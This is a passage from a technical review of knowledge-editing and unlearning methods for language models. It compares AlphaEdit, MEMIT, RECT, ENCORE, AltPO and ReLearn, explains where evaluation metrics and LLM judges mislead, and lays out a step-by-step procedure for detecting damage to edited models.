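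These results agree with the zeros that Ren and colleagues found for ROME and MEMIT after 1,000 edits. They don't cover AlphaEdit, which still had a reliability of 74% after the same number of edits when the model wrote its own answers. So the conclusion that "current approaches" fail at 1,000 edits is too broad.

### Multiple-choice scores and broken prose

In many multiple-choice tests, the model writes nothing. The software compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options and counts the most probable one as its answer. Suppose a damaged model gives option A a probability of 0.0004, the other three options 0.0001 each, and a full stop nearly all the rest. The test records A, which may be correct, but a user would see only a full stop.

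*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* shows a milder version of this. After the 107 ordinary MEMIT edits to Llama2-7b, the researchers tested the model on six tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | Pick one of two options | 78.5% | 70.7% |
| HellaSwag | Pick one of four endings | 57.1% | 47.5% |
| MMLU (four subjects) | Pick one of four answers | 36.9% | 28.3% |
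| LAMBADA | Supply a missing word | 68.1% | 49.2% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Answer from a passage | 20.4% | 6.9% |
| Natural Questions | Answer from memory | 18.6% | 1.2% |

An engineer who ran only PIQA would see the score drop eight points, even though the model had lost nearly all its ability to answer questions from memory in its own words. Perplexity was still far below the study's threshold for collapse.

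Multiple-choice tests make losses look smaller than they are, because a model can still get some answers right by guessing. The MMLU score fell by less than nine points, but it had started only 12 points above the level expected from guessing and ended three points above it. The Natural Questions score may exaggerate the loss, since its exact-match scoring gives no credit for a correct answer with extra words.

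### When gibberish wins at forgetting

A simple forgetting score is the share of answers that don't contain the forbidden fact. An unreadable answer contains no facts, so it counts as a success. R²MU could therefore score perfectly on final answers even though nearly all of them were unreadable.

Maccoby and Wang show that R-TOFU's original score for reasoning traces gives gibberish a better result than a clear refusal. The score has three parts. For the first two, the software finds the most similar sentence in the model's trace for each sentence of the reference trace, averages the similarities and subtracts the average from 1. One part measures similarity with ROUGE-L and the other with cosine similarity. The third part is a language model's judgement.

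In one example, the model has to say which award an invented author received. With the method Maccoby and Wang propose, the model restated the question in its trace, began to recall the author and then declined to answer. With R²MU, it produced a long string of full stops and commas.

| Part of the score | Coherent refusal | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − cosine similarity | 0.346 | 0.876 |
| 1 − ROUGE-L | 0.650 | 0.989 |

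Neither the refusal nor the collapsed trace revealed the award. The refusal lost marks because its harmless opening sentences matched the reference. The collapsed trace scored higher than the refusal on both parts for 385 of the 400 questions.

R-TOFU's original score for final answers has related faults that lower the scores of refusals. A refusal that repeats the author's name can score as low as 0.30 to 0.50 because it resembles the reference answer. For four of the 400 questions, the reference answer is that no information is available, so a proper refusal scores close to zero.

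Maccoby and Wang stand to gain from this criticism, because the original scores disadvantage their own method, but the example makes the fault easy to check. Their replacement doesn't fully solve the problem, because their judge rates only how much of the fact remains in a trace. R²MU still scores 0.999 or 1.000 on that scale, so they have to report collapses separately to show what went wrong.

### Combining several scores

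An arithmetic mean can hide one very bad result. Scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 have an arithmetic mean of 0.63. The harmonic mean is lower:

4 / (1/0.8 + 1/0.8 + 1/0.8 + 1/0.1) = 0.29

The combined scores for the repaired versions of ROME are harmonic means. The lowest component affects a harmonic mean most because its reciprocal is the largest, and if any component falls to zero, so does the mean. This suits a model that has to be competent in every respect. With an ordinary average, r-ROME's score after 5,000 sequential edits would have been 84.5 instead of 80.2.

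Maccoby and Wang calculate their utility score as the harmonic mean of ROUGE-L, cosine similarity, entailment and token entropy on each set of questions. The combined score can't show whether the model lost facts or fluency, so the separate scores are worth publishing too.

A harmonic mean also can't catch a failure that every component scores highly. R-TOFU's original trace score is a harmonic mean. If its judge gave both traces in the award example a perfect 1, the punctuation trace would score 0.95 and the refusal trace 0.55.

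### How far can judges be trusted?

A language model used as a judge can recognise that "Finland's oldest city" and "Turku" may be the same answer, which a measure of word overlap can't. Such judges can also make mistakes, and the published checks on them vary in quality.

Ren and colleagues report the 96% agreement with people mentioned earlier. Yang and colleagues say that human checks favoured their judge over exact matching but give no figure. For the 94% agreement between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, Maccoby and Wang also report Cohen's κ, which corrects for lucky agreement:

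κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their κ was 0.907, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 35% agreement. The two models also ranked the reasoning traces in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.963. This agreement is strong, but it doesn't establish that the judgments are correct, because κ would stay high if both models mistook a plausible invention for a refusal. A judge that usually agrees with people on short factual answers may also do worse on long, damaged traces.

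People can judge the damage, but their ratings depend on the scale. Gu, Zhang and colleagues had two experts rate answers to 20 main questions and related ones from 0 to 5. An essentially correct answer earned a 5 even if it wasn't fluent, so the ratings could miss broken prose. The scale was meant to catch answers that begin correctly and then go wrong, which would pass a test of the first token.

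| Method | Edit success | Average rating before | Average rating after | Rise in U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 96.6% | 3.75 | 3.32 | 35% |
| MEMIT | 91.6% | 3.77 | 3.08 | 43% |
| ROME | 91.6% | 2.78 | 2.18 | 54% |

Ratings fell with every method even though edit success was above 90%, which supports the claim that standard scores miss some damage. The results are weaker evidence that U measures how bad the damage is, because there are only three methods and MEMIT's rating fell by more points than ROME's. The ratings before editing also differed. They should have been equal if all three tests used the same model and questions, so something other than the editing method probably varied.

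### An evaluation in seven steps

This order begins with cheap tests and leaves the expensive ones for models that pass.

1. **Record a baseline.** Run every test below on the unedited model, with the same prompts, length limits and sampling settings. Run it twice. The difference between the runs shows how much variation to ignore, and only a larger change later on indicates damage.
2. **Ask the edited questions.** Include paraphrases, and let the model write and stop by itself. A missing new answer means that the edit failed. A correct answer followed by repetition or a contradiction indicates damage. After unlearning, sort the replies into leaks, false answers, refusals and gibberish, and count each as a share of all replies.
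3. **Ask close but unrelated questions.** Start with other facts about Tilvik, then ask about other novelists, then about subjects far from literature. Previously correct answers that are now wrong indicate damage, especially if "Turku" appears in them.
4. **Request free-form writing.** Ask for a few paragraphs on ordinary subjects. More loops, more nonsense or more replies that reach the length limit than in the baseline indicate damage. Perplexity is a quick first check, but the engineer should look for a large rise and not only for a value above 1,000.
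5. **Set long reasoning problems.** Read the traces as well as the final answers, and allow enough space for a normal solution. Lower accuracy, traces that never end, and conclusions that don't follow from the steps all indicate damage.
6. **Take repeated samples.** Ask each question several times in several wordings. Answers that vary more than before suggest instability, while a single collapse among many good replies may reveal a rare fault. If a model collapses in 5% of its replies, one sample will miss the fault 95% of the time, but 20 independent samples have a 64% chance of including at least one collapse.
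7. **Repeat the tests as edits accumulate.** Retest the oldest edits as well as the newest. When Yang and colleagues inserted 100 facts into Llama-3-8b with MEMIT, in five batches of 20, reliability on the first batch declined sharply as later batches went in. A steady decline suggests accumulated interference. A sudden drop may come from one disabling edit, which the engineer can find by saving a copy of the weights at each checkpoint and testing the edits made since the last good copy.

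## How can knowledge edits be made less harmful?

Engineers can make edits less harmful by restricting what each edit is allowed to change. The best-tested such method, AlphaEdit, kept an 8-billion-parameter model's general abilities largely intact through 3,000 edits in batches of 100, but the model had lost most of its general knowledge by 10,000 edits. Papers on newer methods report reaching 10,000 edits without such losses, but on tests that reveal little about free writing or long reasoning.

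| What the method restricts | Method | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| The weights changed | RECT | It discards the smallest relative changes |
| The directions changed | AlphaEdit | It changes the matrix only along directions that a sample of ordinary keys hardly uses |
| The search for the new value | Early stopping, length caps | The optimiser stops sooner or can't move as far |
| The size of the update | PRUNE, norm constraints | They limit how much the edited matrix can grow or distort |

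All of these methods assume that the code calculates its update correctly, which ROME's original code did not.

### Keeping only the largest relative changes

Gu and colleagues noticed that most of a ROME update consists of small changes. After one edit to GPT-2 XL, only 10% of the entries in the edited matrix had moved by more than 17.1% of their original size. RECT, short for "relative change in weight", keeps the large changes and drops the rest. For each entry it calculates

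δ = |ΔW / W|

It then keeps the k% of entries with the highest δ and sets the rest of ΔW to zero.

Suppose four weights are 2, 0.1, −1 and 0.5, and an edit would add 0.1, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.01 to them. The relative changes are 0.05, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.02. With k = 50, RECT keeps the additions of 0.05 and 0.2. It drops the addition of 0.1, which is larger than 0.05 but applies to a much larger weight. If every entry of the key is 1, the full update changes the output by 0.36 and the trimmed update changes it by 0.25, so trimming removes almost a third of the edit's effect on the output.

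Gu and colleagues used RECT to trim ROME and MEMIT updates, keeping only the 40% of entries with the largest relative changes. The models kept more than 94% of their reliability and generalization, and locality improved. Keeping only 20% could remove too much of the edit. Keeping a random 40% worked less well than RECT, which suggests that the relative size of a change helps identify which entries matter to an edit.

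On GPT-2 XL, trimming preserved more ability on most general tasks, including summarisation and question answering, but sentiment analysis remained a problem. The researchers left longer series of edits for later work. When Ren and colleagues tested a reasoning model edited with RECT, it scored zero after 100 edits. One likely reason is that RECT doesn't account for which inputs use a weight, so the trimmed updates can still accumulate along directions the model uses to process other text.

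### How AlphaEdit chooses safe directions

MEMIT trades errors on new facts against errors on old ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to remove this trade-off by allowing only updates that don't change the layer's outputs for a sample of old keys. The method prepares each edited layer in three steps.

1. **Estimate the keys to preserve.** The engineer runs the model on 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and collects the keys as the columns of a matrix, K₀.
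2. **Find directions they hardly use.** The software calculates the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. Each eigenvector is a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the keys point along it. AlphaEdit keeps the eigenvectors with eigenvalues up to 0.01 as the columns of a matrix Û.
3. **Build the projection.** This is P = ÛÛᵀ. Multiplying a key by P removes everything except the part that lies along the kept directions.

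AlphaEdit then adds only updates of the form ΔP to the weights. If the kept eigenvalues were exactly zero, PK₀ would be zero too, and

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

so every preserved key would return its old value, however large Δ was.

To insert new facts, the software minimises

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

- K₁ and V₁ hold the new facts' keys and values, so the first term measures how far the edit is from its goal.
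- The middle term penalises large updates.
- Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, so the last term discourages changes to facts that the engineer has already inserted.

Let R = V₁ − WK₁ be the gap that the edit must close. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(ΔPK₁ − R)K₁ᵀP + ΔP + ΔPKₚKₚᵀP = 0

Moving R to the other side and collecting the terms in ΔP gives

ΔP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I) = RK₁ᵀP

where I is the identity matrix. The update is therefore

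ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

MEMIT's formula includes the covariance of ordinary keys inside the inverse. AlphaEdit's formula leaves it out because the projection P already protects those keys. P depends only on the original model, so the engineer calculates it once and reuses it for every edit.

### A case with two-number keys

Suppose the preserved key is (1, 0), the new key is (1, 1), and the edit must change the new key's output by r. The smallest update that does this is

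ΔW = r × (1, 1) / 2 = (r/2, r/2)

It changes the new key's output by r/2 + r/2 = r, but it also changes the preserved key's output by r/2.

The only direction that the preserved key doesn't use is (0, 1). The projection therefore sets the first number of every key to zero and turns (1, 1) into (0, 1). The smallest projected update is

ΔW = (0, r)

This update changes the new key's output by r and leaves the preserved key's output unchanged. However, its norm is r, about 1.41 times the ordinary update's norm of roughly 0.71r.

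The update has to grow because it can act only on the part of the new key that is perpendicular to the preserved key. If the new key were (1, 0.1), almost parallel to the preserved one, the projected update would be (0, 10r). The output for an unprotected key such as (0, 1) would then change by 10r. If the new key were (2, 0), the projection would remove all of it, and the edit would be impossible.

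AlphaEdit's penalty on large updates prevents the explosion by weakening the edit. In this example the formula delivers only a fraction of the intended change:

q² / (q² + 1)

where q is the length of the new key after projection. For (1, 1) the fraction is a half, and for (1, 0.1) it is about 1%. Real keys have a different scale, so these fractions are only illustrative. They do show why a new key close to the preserved ones tends to produce a failed edit instead of a broken model.

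### Limits of the protection

AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the sampled keys, which come from Wikipedia facts. Computer code, dialogue and long division may produce keys unlike these. The keys are also sampled from the model before it is edited. AlphaEdit changes five consecutive layers in Llama3-8B, and an edit to one layer alters the hidden states that reach the next, so the keys there can differ from the sampled ones.

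An exact guarantee would also prevent some useful edits. If the sample contained Maren Tilvik's key, no projected update could change her birthplace. AlphaEdit can edit well-known subjects partly because its cutoff is approximate, which also means that preserved values can change slightly.

Edits must also share the usable directions. The example has only one, and the first edit has used it. A second new key, (2, −1), becomes (0, −1) after projection, so the first edit has already changed the output for this key by −r. The engineer can't choose a different value for it without altering the first edit. In general, m free directions can hold independent new values for at most m keys.

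It is unclear how many directions are free in a real model, because the appendix by Gu, Zhang and colleagues is inconsistent. It can be read to mean that either a few dozen directions per layer are free or nearly all of them are. The second reading is more plausible, because the first leaves only 145 free directions across the five edited layers, which could hardly hold the 2,000 facts that AlphaEdit inserted in its original tests. The second reading would also fit Ren and colleagues' finding that AlphaEdit preserved a model's ten strongest directions while distorting many weaker ones.

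The cutoff of 0.01 could explain the confusion. If the software adds up all 100,000 keys, as the paper's notation implies, a direction counts as free only when the typical key extends less than about 0.0003 along it. If the software averages them, the limit is 0.1, and far more directions qualify. AlphaEdit then protects only the directions that ordinary text uses most, much less than the paper's proof guarantees.

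The penalty for disturbing earlier edits can cause a different problem when a fact changes twice. Suppose the engineer has changed Tilvik's birthplace to Turku and later learns that it was Oulu. Both edits use the same key, so one term in the objective pulls the value towards the one for Oulu while another keeps it at the one for Turku. If r is the change needed to reach the value for Oulu and x is the change actually made, minimising (x − r)² + x² gives x = r/2, so the second correction makes only half the needed change in that layer.

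### The original results

Fang and colleagues inserted 2,000 facts into three models, 100 at a time. The next table shows their results for Llama3-8B. The first two result columns are CounterFact scores, where chance is 50%. A low fluency score indicates repetitive text.

| Method | New facts | Neighbours | Fluency | New facts (ZsRE) | Unrelated questions (ZsRE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.85% | 89.48% | 635.23 | 36.99% | 31.89% |
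| MEMIT | 65.65% | 51.56% | 437.43 | 34.62% | 18.49% |
| PRUNE | 68.25% | 49.82% | 418.03 | 24.77% | 20.69% |
| RECT | 66.05% | 61.41% | 526.62 | 86.05% | 31.67% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.90% | 67.88% | 622.49 | 94.47% | 32.55% |

AlphaEdit scored highest in every column among the edited models. Its weak point is the neighbour score, which fell by more than 21 points despite the guarantee. The sampled keys evidently didn't protect many of the neighbouring subjects.

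The researchers also ran six general tests, all with a fixed set of possible answers. AlphaEdit kept the model's scores at their original level through 3,000 edits, while scores with the competing methods were approaching zero after 2,000.

The comparison isn't quite fair to MEMIT. Fang and colleagues used its original code, which doesn't protect earlier edits, so the two methods differ in more than the projection. In a cleaner test, they added only the projection to MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT. Editing scores rose by 28.24% on average and general scores by 42.65%, which is good evidence that the projection itself helps.

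Inserting 2,000 facts in batches of 100 takes only 20 weight updates, whereas Ren and colleagues updated the weights after every fact. This difference may help explain why RECT did well on ZsRE here but failed within 100 edits in their tests.

An edited model can write fluently and still make false claims that the edit was not meant to introduce. One edit changed GPT-2 XL to place Lower Assam in Romania. The MEMIT-edited model answered a related prompt with fragments such as "Mediterranean" and "Mar". The AlphaEdit version wrote readable travel advice but named the Italian city of Bari as the capital of Romania.

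### Did independent tests agree?

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, ran the official code on the same three models. Their scores for new facts, paraphrases and neighbours were within about two points of the published ones. But these scores compare probabilities, and the text the models wrote was incoherent.

The original paper measured text quality partly by its similarity to a Wikipedia article about the new answer. The edited Llama3-8B scored 32.40 in the original paper but only 3.44 in the reproduction. The unedited model scored 3.55 in the reproduction, so these figures don't show that editing caused the low score. Suresh and Hariharan suspected the code's text generator, which may mishandle prompts of different lengths. With a standard generator, the unedited models scored close to the published results, but the edited models still wrote incoherently.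 They could not determine whether the code or the edits were responsible.

In tests by Ren and colleagues, a model wrote correct answers to most edited questions after more than 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit, so the method does not inevitably make a model incoherent.

AlphaEdit also worked on some newer models but not on others. After 2,000 edits, the success rate on CounterFact was 99.80% in Qwen2.5-3B, 97.45% in Llama3.2-3B and 91.70% in Llama3.2-1B, but 48.85% in Phi-3 and 45.25% in Gemma-2. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each feed-forward network before adding it to the hidden state, and Suresh and Hariharan suggest that this distorts the edit. The Phi-3 result is weak evidence against AlphaEdit because something was probably wrong with the test. Even before editing, Phi-3 gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one on 46% of prompts, compared with 8% to 22% for the original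 three models.

Even for single edits, AlphaEdit's advantage over MEMIT depends on the model. Gu, Zhang and colleagues measured how much more a model's answers varied after an edit. In Llama3-8B, the variation rose by 24% to 49% with AlphaEdit and by 42% to 55% with MEMIT. In Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit had no advantage. The variation rose by 15% to 53% with AlphaEdit and by 12% to 52% with MEMIT.

### What happens by 10,000 edits?

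Suresh and Hariharan continued to 10,000 edits, as did Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, later renamed *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization*. The table shows AlphaEdit's CounterFact scores on Llama3-8B.

| Edits | Tested by | New facts | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Suresh and Hariharan | 99.25% | 93.40% | 68.96% |
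| 5,000 | Suresh and Hariharan | 49.02% | 49.74% | 49.49% |
| 10,000 | Suresh and Hariharan | 69.35% | 60.75% | 52.86% |
| 10,000 | Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues | 72.67% | 63.44% | 52.90% |

The two teams' results agree closely at 10,000 edits, so the decline by that point is well supported. The scores at 5,000 edits are suspicious because GPT-J's score for new facts rose from 48.28% there to 97.83% at 10,000, and further edits would not normally repair a model that had fallen to chance level. Suresh and Hariharan say this recovery may come from the evaluation. Their conclusion that AlphaEdit breaks down at around 5,000 edits is therefore less certain than the decline by 10,000.

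Scores on general tests fell more slowly. Llama3-8B's score on MMLU fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. After about 5,000 edits, the score also dropped sharply on XSTest, a safety test that checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that only sound dangerous.

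### Stopping the search early

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all search for a value that makes the new answer likely, and the search usually makes it more likely than necessary. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues found that the unedited Llama3-8B recalled facts with an average probability of 0.49, while edited facts had probabilities of 0.75 to 0.99.

Their remedy stops the search once the new answer is the most probable one after every random prefix in the search. The model would already give that answer, so raising its probability further adds little. The next table gives results for Llama3-8B after 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. EMMET is a version of ROME that can insert several facts at once.

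| Method | Probability of edited facts | New facts | Neighbours | Fluency | Seconds per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.77 | 49.68% | 51.31% | 373.48 | 8.71 |
| MEMIT, stopped early | 0.41 | 65.78% | 50.25% | 560.78 | 3.31 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.75 | 72.67% | 52.90% | 465.81 | 9.44 |
| AlphaEdit, stopped early | 0.33 | 88.43% | 56.50% | 565.36 | 3.43 |
| EMMET | 0.99 | 85.03% | 49.08% | 567.34 | 7.65 |
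| EMMET, stopped early | 0.61 | 92.96% | 55.74% | 564.82 | 1.86 |

Early stopping improved nearly every score and cut the time per edit by more than 60%. It also delayed the loss of general ability with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, though not with EMMET.

The researchers take this as support for their hypothesis that overfitting to the new facts causes part of the damage. EMMET doesn't fit this explanation well, because it gave edited facts the highest probability of the three methods, yet also retained the most new facts without early stopping. Another possible explanation is that a shorter search changes the value less, which makes the update smaller. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by keeping the size of the updates the same while varying the probability of the edited facts.

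Engineers can also cap the length of the vector the search produces, although a tighter cap only delays the vector's growth over a long series of edits. Gu, Zhang and colleagues report that, for single edits, lowering the cap from 4 to 0.75 (AlphaEdit's setting) reduced the average length from 23.1 to 6.9.

### Limiting the growth of the matrix

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues also found that the norms of the edited matrices in Llama3-8B grew over the long series of edits, to more than ten times their original size with MEMIT and about twice with AlphaEdit. A matrix with a larger norm produces larger outputs on average, so the edited layers increasingly outweigh information from the rest of the model. The researchers call this "importance hacking" because it makes edits succeed at the expense of other abilities.

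The full method, ENCORE, combines early stopping with a constraint on the norm of the edited matrix. The constraint still allows a closed-form solution, so the software can calculate each update directly. The paper claims that ENCORE made 10,000 edits without losing performance on the six general tests that AlphaEdit used. It also reports that ENCORE was 61% faster than MEMIT and 64% faster than AlphaEdit on Llama3-8B. Both figures imply about 3.4 seconds per edit, roughly the same as early stopping alone, so the norm constraint seems to add little time.

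PRUNE, a method from 2024, limits the edited weight matrix's condition number, which is the matrix's largest singular value divided by its smallest. If the singular values are 10 and 1, the condition number is 10. If an edit raises the larger value to 1,000, the condition number also rises to 1,000, and small differences in the input can then cause disproportionately large differences in the output.

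PRUNE did poorly in tests by Fang and colleagues. In GPT-J, its success rate on ZsRE was 0.15%, compared with 94.91% for MEMIT. But PRUNE's code wasn't public, so the researchers wrote their own version from the description in the PRUNE paper. A gap that large may come from a bad setting or a mistake in their version, so the result is weak evidence about the method.

### Comparing the methods

In set-up A, researchers inserted facts in batches of 100 and mainly used the six general tests with fixed answers. In set-up B, they inserted facts one at a time and tested mathematics and science reasoning. Results from A can't be compared with those from B, and results within A are only roughly comparable because different teams ran the tests.

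| Method | Edits | Model | General ability afterwards | Seconds per edit (Llama3-8B) | Set-up and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECT | 100 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Zero | Not reported | B, Ren and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit | 100 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Nearly unchanged | 9.44 | B, Ren and colleagues |
| MEMIT, PRUNE, RECT | 2,000 | Llama3-8B | Heading towards zero | 8.71 for MEMIT | A, Fang and colleagues |
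| AlphaEdit | 3,000 | Llama3-8B | Unchanged | 9.44 | A, Fang and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit | 10,000 | Llama3-8B | Severe loss on MMLU and BoolQ | 9.44 | A, Suresh and Hariharan |
| AlphaEdit, stopped early | 10,000 | Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B | Declines later than without early stopping | 3.43 | A, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues |
| ENCORE | 10,000 | GPT-2 XL, Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B | No loss, according to its authors | About 3.4 | A, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues |

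ENCORE has the most impressive claim, but a model can do well on tests with fixed answers and still write badly. Among these methods, AlphaEdit has the strongest 2026 results on free writing and long reasoning, though the reasoning results cover only 100 edits and the incoherent text in the reproduction remains unexplained.

A publisher with forty dates to correct over a year would probably correct them one at a time, so set-up B is the closer match. Based on its results, AlphaEdit is a reasonable choice for a Llama model, and early stopping takes little extra work to try. For Gemma-2 or Phi-3, the publisher would need to check that the edits work at all before relying on them.

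## How can a model forget and still answer coherently?

An engineer can train a model to give a new answer as well as to avoid the old one. In tests on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, this usually kept replies about the forgotten material readable, whereas gradient ascent and NPO often reduced them to gibberish. But the engineer has to choose the new answer, and every choice has a drawback.

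### What should the model say instead?

Suppose a model must forget that the novelist Maren Tilvik was born in Tartu.

| Replacement | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | I don't know where Maren Tilvik was born. | The model may also refuse questions it should answer. |
| Plausible alternative | Maren Tilvik was born in Riga. | A reader may believe it. |
| The answer of a model that never saw the data | Whatever that model would write, which may be a guess | The engineer can't know it without training such a model. |

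A refusal adds no false claim, but a model can learn to refuse questions outside the topics it was meant to forget. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to answer "No idea" about certain historical topics. When tested on 400 questions about neighbouring subjects, each in ten wordings, the model refused 3.4% of the time overall, but 9.0% of the time on subjects close to the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Iceland and Britain. These questions came from the training data for retained knowledge, so the refusal rate may be higher for neighbouring questions the model was not trained on.

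A refusal can also be dishonest. *Unlearners Can Lie* defines honesty as knowing what one doesn't know and saying so consistently. A model doesn't meet this definition if it says "I don't know" to a question but answers the same question when it is worded differently.

An engineer who trains the model to give a plausible alternative answer is deliberately training it to say something false. That may be harmless when the answer is about an invented novelist, but a false statement about a real person could do more damage than the true statement it replaces.

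Many researchers try to make a model behave as if it had never seen the data, but a model that never saw the data can also answer badly. *Confess What You Know* (2026) asked several models one question about an invented author. The model trained without that author's data produced meaningless repetition, while the paper's own method produced a statement of uncertainty. This is only one example, but it shows that the usual gold standard doesn't guarantee a coherent reply. Engineers can approximate this standard by training the model to imitate a teacher model that has not seen the data. Lizzo and Heck note that this typically requires extra models and outside data, which makes it expensive for large models.

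### What a retain loss protects

Most unlearning methods add a retain loss, usually in one of two forms:

Answer loss = average of −log p(correct answer) over the retain set

Matching loss = average of D(current model, original model) over the retain set

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the current model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's. The answer loss trains the model to give correct answers, while the matching loss trains it to keep the original model's predictions, including the mistaken ones.

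Both losses depend only on text in the retain set. They can also protect the model's performance on similar text, because the model uses the same weights to process it, but this isn't guaranteed.

For example, suppose a retain set holds 400 questions such as "In which country is Turku?", with about 1,200 answer tokens in total. After unlearning, the model answers 99 of 100 new questions of this kind correctly. But none of the answers in the retain set involves carrying a digit from one line to the next, checking an earlier step or ending a long trace. Unlearning could make the model restart every calculation after a few lines without changing the retain loss or the test score. An engineer might only find out when a user asks for a tax calculation that takes 2,000 tokens. Worked solutions in the retain set would include these steps, which is why R²MU includes mathematical traces.

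Unlearning usually does the most damage to retained knowledge that is close to the forget set. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that the retained examples whose representations lay closest to the forget set changed the most after unlearning. The paper's method uses those examples more often in training to counter this. *DUSK* (2025) found that unlearning damaged facts in both the forget and retain data more than facts found only in the retain data, and damaged general abilities the least. For example, if Tilvik's biography and a colleague's describe the same book prize, the model may forget the prize along with Tilvik.

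It is less clear how carefully engineers need to choose neighbouring examples. In *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), replacing them with general Wikipedia text lowered scores on neighbouring facts only slightly, from 0.584 to 0.564 with one retain loss and from 0.616 to 0.603 with the other. *GONE* (2026) replaced 80% of the neighbours with unrelated entities, and locality did not fall (0.882 before, 0.894 after), though the remaining 20% may have been enough to preserve it.

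General test scores are a poor guide to this damage. When *RA²* (2026) compared retain sets of 25 to 500 passages, MMLU scores stayed between 52.9% and 56.6%, but accuracy on questions close to the forgotten topics ranged from 41.8% to 52.0%, with no clear trend. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) criticises an earlier evaluation for testing retention on the training questions. Its own test for a model that must forget the Challenger disaster includes questions that only share a word with the topic, such as one about the depth of the Challenger Deep. These finer tests revealed significant over-forgetting that the earlier evaluation had missed.

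### Training on plausible alternatives

Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, start from the preference loss behind NPO. NPO drops the preferred answer from that loss, and their method, AltPO, puts one back. The model itself writes five false but plausible answers to each forget-set question. Training then minimises

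−(2/β) log σ(β log r₁ − β log r₂) + w × answer loss

The ratios r₁ and r₂ mean the same as in the loss that NPO starts from, with the alternative as the preferred answer and the old answer as the rejected one. The retain loss has weight w.

Differentiating the first term shows that it pushes the old answer down and the alternative up with equal strength:

2r₂^β / (r₁^β + r₂^β)

This strength starts at 1. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the old answer 10¹⁰ times less likely and the alternative 10⁵ times more likely. The strength is then 0.06, compared with 0.18 for NPO at the same point. AltPO therefore slows down sooner once the model has learned the alternative, which may help explain its steadier training.

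The researchers used AltPO to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget 20 authors from the TOFU benchmark. GPT-4o mini judged whether each reply was sensible and consistent with the question. A separate classifier estimated how likely each reply was to be gibberish, and a statistical test compared these estimates with those for a model trained without data on the 20 authors. The first two result columns are p-values, and a value above 0.05 again counts as success.

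| Model | Forgetting | Text quality | General ability | Sensible replies about forgotten authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the authors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| NPO | 0.68 | Below 0.001 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.37 | Below 0.001 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

AltPO matched NPO on forgetting and produced far more sensible replies. The size of that advantage is uncertain because a second table in the paper gives NPO a score of 0.52 instead of 0.20. AltPO's remaining failures were mostly slightly altered names. For example, a question about Maren Tilvik might get an answer about Marta Tilvik.

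Training on the new answers was not enough to make the model forget. When Mekala and colleagues removed the training penalty on the old answer, 95% of replies were sensible, but the p-value for forgetting fell to almost zero.

Using more alternatives improved forgetting and lowered the model's confidence. With one alternative, the model's replies had an average probability of 0.87, and forgetting barely passed the test, with a score of 0.06. With five, the average probability fell to 0.78 and the forgetting score rose to 0.74. The researchers suggest that software could filter out low-confidence replies to prevent misinformation, but with an average of 0.78, many false replies could still have high confidence.

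### Training on vague answers

*ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to give vague answers instead of specific false ones. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewords each forget-set question in several ways and writes relevant answers that leave out the private details. For example, the model being trained learns to answer a request for an author's email address by saying that fans can use conventional electronic communication channels. An automatic check rejects answers that introduce new sensitive details.

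The loss has three parts: the ordinary training loss on the vague answers and some general conversation, plus an answer loss and a matching loss on the retain set. None of them directly lowers the probability of the old answers.

To measure fluency, the researchers combined perplexity with two measures of vocabulary. For a text with N words, V different words and V₁ words that occur only once, these are

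BI = N^(V^−0.165)

HS = 100 log N / (1 − V₁/V)

A lower BI or a higher HS means a richer vocabulary. The Linguistic Score is the harmonic mean of 1/(1 + perplexity), 1/(1 + BI) and HS/(1 + HS).

Suppose a model writes one word 100 times with a perplexity of 1.33. BI is then 100, the three parts are about 0.43, 0.01 and 1.00, and the score is about 0.03. Perplexity alone would have made this text look excellent. But even the unedited model scored only 0.15 on one of the tests, so scores fall in a narrow range.

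The table shows results for Llama-2-7b-chat on KnowUnDo, a benchmark of invented private details, and on TOFU with 20 authors to forget. GPT-4o rated the model's answers to forget-set questions from 1 to 5 for fluency and relevance. An answer counts as forgotten if it contradicts the reference answer or contains few of its key details.

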